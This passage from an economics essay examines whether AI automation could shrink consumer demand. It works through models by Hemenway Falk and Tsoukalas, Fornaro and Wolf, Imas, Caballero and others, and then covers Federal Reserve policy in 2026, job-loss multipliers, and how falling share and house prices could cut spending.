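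If an automated task yields 1.5 units instead of 1, and outside buyers again spend 0.6 per job, the firms automate about 88% of their tasks. Their profit per original job falls from 0.10 to about 0.02, so they would have done better not to automate. But they also produce 44% more than before, at half the price, so although the owners do badly, this is hardly an economic collapse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain in this case, and they don't claim that better AI makes society worse off overall.

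New firms don't solve the problem either. More competitors usually make it worse, but in one case the threat of automation keeps them out. Suppose two firms each earn 1.5 and neither automates, because a firm that did would bear half of the resulting loss in sales. If a third firm entered, that share would fall to a third, all three would automate, and each would earn 0.45. If entry costs 0.8, the third firm stays out, although it could have earned 1.0 without AI. Its absence protects the two existing firms but leaves their customers with less competition.

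Falling wages reduce excess automation more. As people lose their jobs, they compete for the remaining ones, so pay drops and firms save less by using AI. In one of the paper's examples, wages fall by half a percent for each percent of tasks automated. Firms then automate 44% of tasks instead of 65%, and the joint optimum falls to 26%, so the excess shrinks from 30 points to 18. Wages would have to fall to the cost of AI to eliminate the excess. Workers would then keep their jobs, but their pay would be so low that this would do little to support consumer demand.

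In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the product. The extension that matters most for total demand lets them spend part. If they spend half, a firm in the example behaves as though the market had four firms instead of seven, and automates 61% of its tasks instead of 65%. The effect on sales is much larger, because each automated task removes 0.35 of workers' spending, but its saving of 0.7 adds 0.35 of owners' spending, which cancels the loss. Sales still fall, but only because integrating AI costs money, which reduces profits and therefore what owners buy. The model doesn't specify who receives that money.

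### Where the money goes

In the first example, firms that automate 65% of tasks stop paying 0.65 in wages per original job. They instead pay 0.195 for AI and 0.211 to integrate it, or about 0.41 in total. In a real economy, this money would go to other people, perhaps chip makers, electricians and consultants, who would spend some of it. The model counts the 0.41 only as a cost to firms and leaves out any sales that would come from this spending.

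*When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand* raises related objections: the model has a single sector with identical firms, sets owners' spending to zero, and treats AI's abilities and costs as fixed and known. It also objects that the economy is closed, which is not quite accurate because the model includes spending from outside the sector. The relevant flaw is that this spending is fixed, so it can't rise when outsiders earn more.

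The June version of *The AI Layoff Trap* answers the general form of this objection, which is that in a whole economy, owners might spend their extra income on other things, or save it, which should lower interest rates and raise investment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that neither the spending nor the investment does much for companies that sell to the mass market.

The first reason given is that rich people already have as much as they want of most ordinary goods, so they spend extra income on luxuries. A company that makes cheap furniture can't quickly start building yachts. This is plausible and explains why the furniture company loses sales, but it doesn't explain why sales would fall across the whole economy, because the yacht builder gains customers and may hire people.

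The second reason is that interest rates can't fall much if they are already near zero, and lower rates do little for workers whose loss is permanent, since they can't sensibly borrow against pay that isn't coming back. The limit near zero would matter in a deep slump, but not in the United States in late 2026, when economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. And borrowing by others, such as a company building a power plant, would support demand just as well as borrowing by displaced workers. Settling this requires a model of the whole economy that includes saving and investment, such as Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf's.

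The race that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe requires heavy investment, which makes investment especially important. *marx keynes and ai* likens their result to Karl Marx's idea that competition forces firms into actions that undermine the system they all depend on. It also cites the economist James Crotty, who combined Marx with Keynes and wrote about "competitively coerced investment". A firm may suspect that a new technology is overpriced but buy it anyway, because sitting out while rivals spend billions seems even riskier. The essay argues that a tax is too mild a remedy and that society should coordinate investment.

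But while such a race lasts, it supports demand. If companies spend more on data centers than they save on wages, total spending rises, even if the investment turns out badly. Unlike *The AI Layoff Trap*, Crotty's argument fits a sequence in which a boom comes first and trouble follows when the companies find that they have built too much.

American figures for early 2026 look more like the boom. Business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to growth in the first quarter, and the household saving rate fell to 3.6% in March, its lowest since late 2022. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this consistent with the strain their model predicts, but it fits the optimists' account at least as well. The low saving rate could reflect strain if families were running down their savings to keep up their spending, as people do after losing a job. But it also means that households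 are still spending most of their income, and strong investment would help prevent a shortage of demand.

The paper also predicts that profits should fall in industries where many competing firms lay off large numbers of people because of AI, and it suggests testing this in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Falling profits would count against the expectation that owners will get rich from automation. But they would be weak evidence of the externality, because layoffs and low profits also occur together in a recession, or in a price war where competitors pass their savings on to customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement hasn't reached the scale at which the effect would show, and that they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

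### Workers who cannot borrow

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi found a different reason for excessive automation in *Inefficient Automation* (2025). People who lose their jobs need time to move into new ones, and most can't borrow much in the meantime.

Suppose a company automates a warehouse, and one of its workers loses $10,000 in pay this year but gains $12,000 three years later from a better job and cheaper goods. At an interest rate of 4%, the later gain is worth about $10,700 today, so she comes out ahead if she can borrow against it. If no bank will lend to her, she may miss her rent this year, and she would give up part of the $12,000 to have the automation happen later. The company compares present and future money at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly she needs cash now, so it automates too soon.

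In Beraja and Zorzi's model, firms can automate too much even if none of them loses customers. A monopolist would make the same mistake, whereas in the layoff trap it would automate the right amount. The layoff trap would still exist if everyone could borrow freely, and because it reduces profits, it would be a problem even if nobody cared about the workers. Beraja and Zorzi argue for intervening because of the harm to displaced workers, and they recommend slowing automation while those workers find new jobs.

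The two problems can make each other worse. Households with few savings already cut their spending the most for each dollar they lose. If they also can't borrow, they cut it further for each dollar of lost pay, and other firms lose more sales.

Of the two, Beraja and Zorzi's result needs fewer unusual assumptions. It is also closer to the sequencing argument's concern with speed, because the harm comes from the wait between losing one job and settling into another. The result gives a good reason to think that automation can go too fast even when it eventually makes society richer, but much less reason to expect a shortage of customers, because the income the warehouse worker loses may still reach somebody who spends it.

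## When a lower labor share shrinks the whole economy

Many forecasts of an AI boom rely on *Hulten's theorem*, under which making an input cheaper raises output in proportion to that input's share of total costs. If wages in some field amount to 10% of national output and software can do the work for almost nothing, output should grow by about 10%. This assumes that the displaced workers move to other jobs and that somebody buys the extra goods; otherwise, the same software can shrink the economy.

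### An economy without investment

Imas starts with a very simple case, in which firms produce only what consumers buy and nobody invests. Some consumption, the baseline, doesn't depend on current income. The rest depends on how much of each extra dollar people spend, averaged over workers and owners:

average MPC = labor share × workers' MPC + owners' share × owners' MPC

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average MPC)

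At first, workers get 60% of income and have an MPC of 0.9, while owners get 40% and have an MPC of 0.2. The average MPC is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

Then AI cuts the labor share to 5% and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption, but only to 40. The average MPC falls to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235, and output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

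If firms kept producing 100, households would want to buy only 40 + 23.5 = 63.5 and save the other 36.5. Since nobody invests, goods worth that amount would go unsold. Firms cut production, and incomes fall until households as a group no longer save anything, which happens when production reaches 52.

Baseline consumption rises so little because Imas assumes that people already have nearly everything they want. He borrows an example from the economist Luis Garicano. In 1800 lighting a home cost a day's wage, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000, but nobody wanted 40,000 times as much of it. The example is convincing for light, but the model holds only if the same is true of nearly everything people buy.

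How far the labor share has to fall before output shrinks depends heavily on this baseline. With Imas's MPCs, the thresholds are:

| Rise in baseline consumption | Output shrinks if the labor share falls below |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |

Imas doubts that growth would turn negative, partly because the labor share would have to fall a long way. But in his own example it wouldn't have to fall that far. Baseline consumption rises by only 5%, so a labor share of 56% would already shrink the economy. His reason holds if people buy much more when goods get cheaper. For example, if they spent the same amount of money on baseline goods after prices fell by 30%, they would get 43% more goods, and output would shrink only if the labor share dropped below about 37%.

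Imas's other reasons are stronger. People would probably keep some work that requires physical presence or personal trust, and he doubts that almost complete automation, satisfied owners and passive governments would all occur together.

### Adding investment

In a second version, Imas lets firms invest. The economy has capital worth three times its yearly output and at first invests 15% of that output. To keep output at 100 after the labor share falls to 5%, investment would have to rise above half of output. Even China, known for its high investment, has never invested half of its output.

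If interest rates can't fall far enough for this to happen, and investment stays at 15% of firms' sales, output falls to about 37. This is lower than the 52 in the first version because firms that lose customers also order fewer machines from one another.

Income-related consumption of 62 and investment of 15 leave a baseline of 23 out of the 100. Even a much smaller drop in the labor share, from 60% to 57%, cuts output by about 8% if the baseline doesn't rise.

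Imas argues that cutting interest rates wouldn't help, because the cost of borrowing isn't the problem when workers have no income and owners have all they want. That may be right when the labor share is 5%, but it is much less obvious at 57%, and a model that includes a central bank produces a different result.

### A three-point fall in the labor share

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) built such a model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In the model, production consists of many tasks. Machines can do some of them, only people can do the rest, and AI raises the number that machines can do. If machines do 40% of the tasks, the machines' owners get 40% of the income.

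Workers in the model have no savings and spend all their pay each year. The owners, who represent the richest 10% of households, enjoy being wealthy as well as buying things, so the richer they get, the larger the share of any extra income they save. With Fornaro and Wolf's numbers, an extra dollar of wealth raises owners' yearly consumption by about one cent. A lasting extra dollar of yearly profit is worth about $4.90 in wealth, so it adds about five cents to their yearly consumption.

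Other estimates are similarly low. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) combines data on who owns shares and how shareholders spend, and estimates 1.6 cents of consumption per dollar of AI profits reflected in higher share prices. Its numbers are inputs for testing a model and don't measure AI's actual effect on the economy.

Wages in dollars adjust slowly, so people can be out of work for lack of demand.

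Suppose AI raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43%, and the central bank keeps the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, where it was. Total spending is

output = workers' spending + owners' consumption + investment

Workers spend exactly what they earn, so their wages cancel out and leave

owners' share × output = owners' consumption + investment

At a constant interest rate, what owners consume and what firms invest both depend on the owners' total income. Only one level of that income satisfies the equation, and in the example it is 40. If 40 has to be 43% of output instead of 40%, output must be smaller:

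new output ÷ old output = old owners' share ÷ new owners' share = 40 ÷ 43 = 0.93

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out the underlying idea in the 1930s. When workers spend all they earn, owners as a group get back only what they spend and invest. If owners take a larger share of total income, the total shrinks until they earn the same amount as before.

Workers bear the entire loss. Their income drops from 60 to 53 because output is lower and they get a smaller share of it. With Fornaro and Wolf's parameters, employment falls by about 13%, roughly twice as much as in the American recession of 2007–2009.

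Fornaro and Wolf call the result a paradox of productivity, because firms automate to sell more and can end up selling less. The demand externality is the same as in *The AI Layoff Trap*, but Fornaro and Wolf model the whole economy, including the owners' spending and investment. In both models, the worst case for automating firms occurs only when AI is just slightly cheaper than people. Firms that automate sell fewer goods than before if their costs fall by less than about 7%. With the parameters of the main example, their costs fall by 23% and they sell about a fifth more, while the firms that didn't automate lose sales.

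### The same technology with full employment

Now let the central bank set whatever interest rate keeps everyone employed. The same three-point shift produces a boom. In the long run, Fornaro and Wolf's formulas give these amounts:

| | Before AI | Constant interest rate | Full employment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' consumption | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Investment | 29 | 29 | 36 |
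| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |

The owners consume about the same amount in all three cases. The difference comes from investment, which has to rise by almost a quarter. Workers end up better off than before, since 57% of 110 is more than 60% of 100. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It estimates that more automation in the United States would lower labor's share further but raise the average wage. That estimate is for a competitive economy and doesn't cover workers who are unemployed because firms lack customers.

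The 10% gain in potential output takes years to arrive because most of it depends on firms enlarging their capital stock by about 23%. With the machines and buildings that exist when AI improves, potential output rises by only about 0.6%. At first, workers have a smaller share of an economy that has barely grown, so they consume less than before even though they all have jobs.

Workers in this model, like the fishers on Imas's island, can take up any remaining task immediately, so even the good outcome doesn't account for the time they would need to retrain.

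### Inflation first

In the early years, more people have to find work in fewer tasks, and firms will hire them all only if real wages fall. Employers seldom cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through higher prices.

In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, half of the automation happens in the first year. Real wages must then fall by about 2.2% to keep everyone employed, which happens through prices rising faster than wages. Later, as firms install the new machines, workers become more productive, and real wages end up about 4.5% higher than at the start.

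A central bank causes avoidable unemployment if it refuses to accept the early inflation. If it holds prices completely steady, employment falls by about 4% in the first year.

The usual view is that better technology lowers prices, and Fornaro and Wolf agree that it eventually does. The early inflation is worst for technology that replaces people without making production much cheaper, such as a program that answers customer calls slightly more cheaply than a person. A very productive AI could lower prices from the start, because the savings would outweigh the loss of tasks.

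### Running out of interest rate cuts

The *natural rate of interest* is the real interest rate at which total spending is just enough for full employment. It rises early in the boom because firms want to borrow and build. Once firms have most of the machines they need, investment slows and no longer makes up for weak spending by workers, whose share of income has fallen. The natural rate then drops below its starting level, from 5.5% before the boom to about 4.7% in the main example.

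The 5.5% is the return on machines and buildings, but central banks set a much lower rate on safe, short-term loans. Fornaro and Wolf therefore add a version in which savers accept a return 5 percentage points lower on bonds because bonds are easy to sell. The natural rate on bonds then starts at 0.5%, rises during the investment boom and ends up at about −0.35%. The central bank in the model can't set its rate below zero. Economists call this limit the *zero lower bound*, and an economy stuck there is in a *liquidity trap*.

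A third of a percentage point is enough to keep the economy permanently short of demand. Output settles about 2% above its old level instead of 10%, employment stays about 6% below full employment, and workers consume 3% less than they did before AI. The economy has grown by the usual measure, but it is in a slump that interest rates can't end. Fornaro and Wolf would use employment subsidies as well.

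In this version, trouble comes after the investment boom, so society has several years of strong demand to prepare. But if firms can't expand quickly, perhaps because they have to wait for power lines and chips, the boom is weaker and the natural rate can fall from the beginning.

Fornaro and Wolf say they aren't predicting a slump. They also call their view of AI pessimistic in one sense, because they leave out the possibility that it speeds up scientific discovery. If owners and firms expected decades of faster growth as a result, they would spend and invest more today.

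### The last time the labor share fell

The constant-interest-rate result can be tested against US data. According to *Resolving the automation paradox*, the US labor share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, so the owners' share rose from 32.2% to 41.6%. Based on the ratio of those two owners' shares, output should have been 23% lower than if the labor share had not fallen. But output more than doubled over those years, and unemployment in 2019 was below 4%.

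Population and technology were growing too, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of a lower labor share. Still, a loss of nearly a quarter of national output would have been easy to see, so something must have offset most of it.

Lower interest rates probably did much to sustain demand. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from over 8% to about 2%, partly because inflation came down. Fornaro and Wolf cite research by Sophia Cho and John Williams, the head of the New York Fed, which finds that the labor share and the natural rate of interest tend to move together. Households and the government also borrowed heavily.

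This history suggests that a central bank can make up for a large fall in the labor share if the fall is slow. But doing so used up much of the Fed's room to cut interest rates. Its rate was close to zero from late 2008 to 2015, and the economy took years to recover from the financial crisis. If the same decline happened again within five years instead of thirty-two, it would be much harder to offset.

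### When people save too little

In all these models, owners save more than the economy can absorb. In *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, the economy instead saves too little.

People in this model live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each. They work and save when young and spend everything when old. The young either write software or provide services that machines can't, which the paper represents as prayers. Their savings pay for all the economy's machines and buildings.

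Better technology then makes software last longer. At first, programmers' wages rise because firms will pay more for code that stays useful. The young save more, and the economy builds more capital. But old code piles up, and eventually firms need very little new code. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, describes living programmers as competing with dead ones. His example is chess, where nobody has needed a better program for beating humans since IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

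Programmers who can't earn a living from code move into prayer services, which lowers wages there too. Young people with low wages save little, so the next generation has fewer machines to work with. In one simulation reported by Imas, the young save 20% of their wages, and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its original level. Wages end up 25% lower and the capital stock 65% lower. When the young save 85% instead, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

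In Kotlikoff's model, the young can't afford enough capital. He misleadingly presents this as a case of weak demand limiting supply, and asks in his subtitle what happens when nobody can afford what robots produce.

The result also depends on parents leaving nothing to their children. If parents planned for their descendants, the generation that gains from AI would pass on some of its wealth, and the savings wouldn't disappear. Kotlikoff thinks there is hardly any evidence that parents plan this way. He expects output to settle at a permanently lower level rather than collapse entirely, except in extreme cases. He says journals have repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural, and he hopes they are right.

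*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reverses the slump models' result even more directly. When new tasks for people bring the labor share back up from about 40% to 60%, workers spend more of the added income than owners would have, so the saving rate falls and output drops slightly. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, that same tendency to spend means that giving workers more income would raise output. The two results are compatible because more spending raises output in a slump, while an economy at full employment needs more saving to grow.

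Automation can also reduce output through lost experience. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which junior jobs lead to more productive senior ones. If AI takes over the junior work, people earn less early on and wait longer for the rewards of a senior job, so fewer start these careers. Long-run output falls if the AI is only slightly cheaper than the juniors it replaces. This mechanism fits the weak hiring of young Americans better than any model in which businesses lack customers, but the loss of output would build up over whole careers.

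### When owners' saving pays for the boom

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, starts from nearly the same owners as Fornaro and Wolf do and reaches a much happier result. His owners also enjoy wealth for its own sake, so they accept a lower return as they get richer:

interest rate = ρ ÷ (1 + θ × wealth)

Here ρ is the return they would demand if they didn't care about wealth itself, and θ is how much they care about it. If ρ is 6%, they accept a 4% return when θ × wealth is 0.5 and a 2% return when θ × wealth is 2.

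AI shifts income toward these owners, and their savings push interest rates down. Lower rates make it worthwhile to keep a much larger stock of data centers, machines and buildings. An economy can therefore settle with either little capital and high interest rates or a lot of capital and low rates. Once the capital stock passes a threshold between these two states, the economy keeps growing toward the richer one without further help.

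Sensible investors won't take it across the threshold, because starting from a small capital stock they see no reason to pay the high prices that would finance the building. In Caballero's model it takes a period of exaggerated optimism. Investors believe that AI capital will earn an extra return, and their belief fades as the evidence fails to confirm it:

extra return expected after t years = initial expectation ÷ (1 + h × t)

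where h is how quickly they learn. If they start out expecting an extra 6% a year and h is 0.5, they expect 3% after two years and 2% after four. The boom succeeds if firms have built enough by the time the optimism runs out. Otherwise prices crash and the economy drifts back to where it started.

Wages in this model never fall below their initial level, even if the boom fails, in which case investors take the losses. Workers' *share* of income falls because AI does more of the work. But firms install ordinary machines along with the AI, so each worker has at least as much equipment as before, and more if the boom succeeds.

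That last part is too optimistic, because everyone in Caballero's model always has a job, so a crash can't cause unemployment. In a real crash, construction workers and chip makers would lose their pay, and so would people with no connection to AI.

Some evidence supports Caballero's claim about interest rates. He cites a 2025 study by Andrews and Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds tend to fall around major AI model releases. Investors may expect plentiful saving, as he suggests. Expectations of weak demand could also explain the fall, since Fornaro and Wolf's model has low interest rates in the long run too.

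Both models have wealth-loving owners and a falling labor share, but they differ on whether the owners' extra savings turn into investment, and that determines whether the economy booms or slumps. In Caballero's model, interest rates fall until the savings are invested. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, rates stay where they are or hit zero, so the extra saving lowers production instead. The good outcome requires that rates have room to fall and that firms have projects worth starting at low rates.

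### What central banks could do

In 2026 the US economy looked more like the early part of Fornaro and Wolf's boom than the later liquidity trap. That August, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh recalled in *In Our Time* (Warsh 2026) that around the 2008 crisis many economists had expected savings to sit idle for years because there were too few good investments, but he said that times had changed.

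In November, Warsh described three ways AI might affect the economy, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reported as illustrations, not forecasts. In the best scenario, growth stays above its long-run average, the US remains near full employment, and workers and owners both benefit. In another, growth is also above average, but automation pushes unemployment higher than it should be. In the third, returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall, and the economy slows with "a more notable rise in unemployment". Pringle (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* that the Fed's staff are preparing for a range of outcomes that includes attacks on critical infrastructure.

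Rugaber (2026) pointed out in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that Warsh didn't discuss inflation in that speech. He had previously argued that AI would let the economy grow without raising inflation, which might allow lower interest rates. But inflation had just accelerated, which many of his colleagues blamed on data center construction. Many also signaled support for raising rates further, possibly in December.

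Fornaro and Wolf warn about the combination of weak hiring and rising prices, although heavy spending on data centers could produce the inflation even if AI replaced nobody. Whatever causes the inflation, if AI begins to displace many people while prices are still rising at nearly 4% a year, the Fed may hesitate to cut rates even though it has plenty of room to do so. Over the next year or two, monetary policy is more likely to fail this way than because rates hit the zero lower bound.

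The longer-run limit depends on how far the labor share falls. If it fell by ten points instead of three, Fornaro and Wolf's formulas would put the natural rate about 2.3 points lower. The Fed could offset a decline of that size, but if its normal rate is 3.5% now, it would then be about 1.2%. The Fed cut rates by roughly five points in response to each of the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007, so the next ordinary recession would take its rate to zero almost at once. Central banks can also buy long-term bonds to lower other interest rates, as the Fed did after 2008, but the effect is less certain.

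Citrini is right that cheap credit won't make a firm rehire a manager. It can create jobs elsewhere, but the manager may not be able to do them. In Warsh's scenario of fast growth and high unemployment, part of the problem may be that people can't move quickly into the available jobs. If builders can't find electricians while former managers are looking for office work, a rate cut will mostly raise what electricians charge.

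## What could make the fall feed on itself

In every slump, some businesses lay people off because earlier layoffs left them with fewer customers. A slump becomes a collapse only if each round of layoffs causes another of similar size.

Let m be the number of jobs lost in the next round for each job lost in the current one. If m stays the same throughout, then

total job loss = direct loss × (1 + m + m² + ...) = direct loss ÷ (1 − m)

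If automation directly eliminates 5% of jobs, the totals are:

| m | Total job loss |
|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 6.3% |
| 0.4 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 2/3 | 15% |
| 3/4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

If m is below 1, each round of losses is smaller than the last and the losses eventually stop, but the formula sets no limit on them if m is 1 or higher.

### Can 5% become 20%?

In *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 2*, an essay for the policy group New Consensus, Exley warns that if AI displaces 5% of the workforce, total job losses could reach 15%, 20% or more. He gives no calculation, but total losses of 15% to 20% would require an m between 2/3 and 3/4. He also writes that a demand spiral "doesn't stop on its own", which would require an m of at least 1.

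Some research on cities seems to support him. Enrico Moretti, in *Local Multipliers* (2010), found that each new manufacturing job in an American city came with about 1.6 new jobs in local services, and each new skilled job in industries that sell outside the city came with about 2.5. If losses work the same way, m is 0.62 for the manufacturing jobs and 0.71 for the skilled jobs. But a growing city gains partly by drawing workers and customers away from other places, so the national effect should be smaller.

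Studies of government spending provide better national evidence. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich reviewed the research in 2019 and concluded that an extra dollar of spending raises national output by about $1.70 or more if the central bank leaves interest rates alone. Valerie Ramey, in a review the same year, put most estimates between 60 cents and a dollar. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated the data center boom with the Federal Reserve's main economic model and got a result near the top of Ramey's range. Domestic spending worth about 0.3% of GDP raised GDP by only about 0.3%, partly because the Fed in the model raises interest rates in response.

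Even the $1.70 figure gives an m of only 0.7 ÷ 1.7 = 0.41 for jobs lost through weak sales. A job lost to automation should do less damage, because the machine keeps producing and the owners get the wages it saves. In the earlier estimate, a 5% job loss with a fifth of the pay replaced cut consumption by 0.75%, or about 0.5% of output. Multiplying by 1.7 raises the fall in output to about 0.9%. If employment falls by the same percentage, which is a pessimistic assumption, the original 5% job loss grows to about 5.9%.

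Suppose instead that displaced workers replace none of their lost pay and cut their spending by the full amount, while owners spend nothing extra. The total fall is then about 8%, or 11% if everyone displaced earned twice the average. Lost pay alone therefore can't turn 5% into 15%. In Exley's main example, the Great Depression, thousands of banks also failed and share prices collapsed.

### From software loans to mortgages

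In Citrini's scenario, the financial crisis comes from private credit, or loans made by investment funds instead of banks. This lending grows from under $1 trillion in 2015 to more than $2.5 trillion in 2026, and much of it pays for buyouts of software companies. Then AI wipes out those companies' subscription income. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan that lenders now value at 58 cents on the dollar.

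This should be survivable, because investors in these funds commit their money for seven to ten years and can't all withdraw it at once. But the firms that run the funds have also bought life insurers and put policyholders' savings into the same loans. When regulators demand more capital against these loans, the insurers must raise money or sell assets in a falling market. Laid-off professionals drain their savings to pay their mortgages. House prices fall 11% in San Francisco, and lenders begin to doubt whether the country's $13 trillion of home loans are sound.

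Citrini doesn't say how much private credit has gone to software. If a fifth of it had, and every such loan lost the same share of its value as Zendesk's, lenders would lose $210 billion. That is about 2% of the $9 trillion in assets that US insurers hold, according to *Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper that simulates mass layoffs caused by AI. But a few insurers would take most of the losses, and some might fail.

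The mortgage part of the chain has a recent precedent. *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump* (Mian, Rao and Sufi, 2013) compared American neighborhoods and counties during the housing crash of 2006–2009. People cut their spending by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of lost home value. The cut per dollar was three times as large in neighborhoods where mortgages averaged 90% of home values as in those where they averaged 30%. Falling house prices also made it harder to borrow or refinance, especially for people who already owed a lot.

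Mian and Sufi (2012), in *What Explains High Unemployment?*, then tested whether weak spending caused layoffs. If so, restaurants and shops should have cut the most jobs in the counties where households were hit hardest, while factories that sell nationwide should have cut jobs about equally everywhere. They found this pattern, and attributed a large fraction of the job losses of 2007–2009 to the damage to household finances. In their follow-up, *What Explains the 2007-2009 Drop in Employment?*, they found no significant growth in factories and other exporting businesses in the hard-hit counties, so there was little new work there for people laid off from restaurants and shops.

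Economists disagree about how much the debt itself mattered. According to Equitable Growth's *How important was leverage after the U.S. housing bubble burst?*, Greg Kaplan, Kurt Mitman and Giovanni Violante found that debt had little separate effect once they accounted for the fall in house prices. If they are right, falling house prices could sharply reduce spending even where mortgages are small.

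Debt still affects defaults, and Citrini's homeowners, with excellent credit scores and 20% down payments, are in better shape than many were in 2008. Someone who bought an $800,000 house with a $640,000 loan still has $72,000 of equity after prices fall 11%. If she loses her job, she can sell the house and repay the bank. Many such sales would push prices down further, but prices would have to fall much more before lenders lost money on most of these loans. The federal government also backs most American mortgages, though usually not the largest ones, which well-paid office workers are more likely to have.

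American households also owe less relative to their spending than they did in 2008. Their debt was $18.8 trillion at the end of 2025, according to *Modeling ghost GDP*, or about 88% of a year's consumer spending. In 2008 it was about 127%. Even with unemployment at 20%, household defaults in the paper's simulation amount to only 4–5% of that debt. The simulated fall in share prices is much less believable. In the same scenario, shares lose 83–96% of their value while output falls by 11.5%. In the Depression, share prices fell by a comparable amount, but output fell more than twice as much.

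Nonfinancial companies owe another $14.1 trillion. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens thinks the borrowing behind AI probably won't cause a financial crisis, "at least not yet".

### What AI shares do for spending

People spend a little more when their shares rise. Bivens gives a standard estimate of about 2 cents of extra spending per dollar of gains, while Moody's puts it at 5 cents, according to Tannenbaum's *The World Depends On Wealth Effects* (2026). Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) cites Fed research that found 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019.

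Estimates of the total effect vary even more. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, estimates that rising asset prices added only 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2025. Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, attribute about half of that year's 2.1% growth in consumption to rising household wealth. JPMorgan Chase calculated that AI shares alone added $180 billion, or 0.9%, to consumer spending over a year, econjared reports in *Tuesday's Mashed Potatoes*.

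The larger estimates seem more accurate. Bivens estimates that households own about $40 trillion of shares, and the S&P 500 rose 16% in 2025. If households spent 2.7 cents of each dollar gained, their spending would rise by about $170 billion, or 0.8%.

In early November 2026, a fall in the stock market wiped out about $3 trillion. Econbrowser estimates that this would reduce consumption by $80 billion, a small amount compared with the $22.5 trillion that Americans spend each year. The 38% fall in Citrini's scenario would cost households about $15 trillion:

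| Spending cut per dollar lost | Fall in spending | Share of consumption |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 cents | $300 billion | 1.3% |
| 2.7 cents | $410 billion | 1.8% |
| 5 cents | $760 billion | 3.4% |

*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) projects that stock market falls of 25%, 35% and 50% would cause declines in consumption that are "sizable by historical standards". It also finds that consumption has become more responsive to the stock market over time. Because people now own far more shares, this can be true even if they spend less of each dollar they gain.

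Furman is less worried. In his simulation, data centers and the accompanying rise in share prices raised GDP by about 0.6%. Losing both would reduce growth by half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) also predicts that growth would stay positive if AI shares don't recover, but warns that disorderly markets could make people and firms more cautious.

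A fall in share prices can add to mass displacement only if AI keeps taking jobs while shares lose value, perhaps because most companies are running out of customers. Citrini describes a crash of this kind, in which the chip maker Nvidia still reports record sales. If investors instead lose faith because AI doesn't work well enough, spending drops, but companies also have less reason to replace their staff.

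### A very bad case

The example below adds these effects to the earlier estimate for a 5% job loss. It assumes that frightened workers also spend less, shares fall by 38%, and homes, worth close to $50 trillion in all, lose a tenth of their value.

| Cause | Fall in consumption |
|---|---:|
| Pay lost to automation | 0.75% |
| Fear among people who still have jobs | 0.7% |
| Shares, at 2.7 cents per dollar | 1.8% |
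| Homes, at 6 cents per dollar | 1.3% |
| Total | about 4.6% |

That is about 3.1% of output, or 5.3% after multiplying by 1.7. Total job losses would then be a little over 10%, equivalent to an m of about one half. Weak spending alone would eliminate roughly as many jobs as the United States lost in 2007–2009, on top of those lost to automation.

The total is somewhat too high because the figure for homes already includes some effects of local layoffs. The total also assumes that neither the Fed nor Congress responds. Even so, it is well below Exley's 15%. But Citrini's 10.2% unemployment rate would be quite possible if AI eliminated 5% of jobs within a couple of years and asset prices crashed.

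### Do recessions speed up automation?

A slump could also cause more automation. A company with few orders loses little by stopping work to install new software, and managers under pressure may make changes they have put off for years.

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine occupations, such as clerical work and machine operation. Since the 1980s, essentially all of the employment losses in these occupations have come during economic downturns, and the jobs haven't returned afterward. Many routine jobs are in industries that always shrink in recessions, but after earlier recessions the jobs came back.

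Online job ads provide more direct evidence. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn's *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018) showed that employers raised their skill requirements more in cities hit hard by the 2007–2009 recession. The higher requirements lasted at least until the end of 2015, and firms that raised them also tended to invest more in equipment. Routine office jobs changed the most, which is worrying because AI is aimed at office work.

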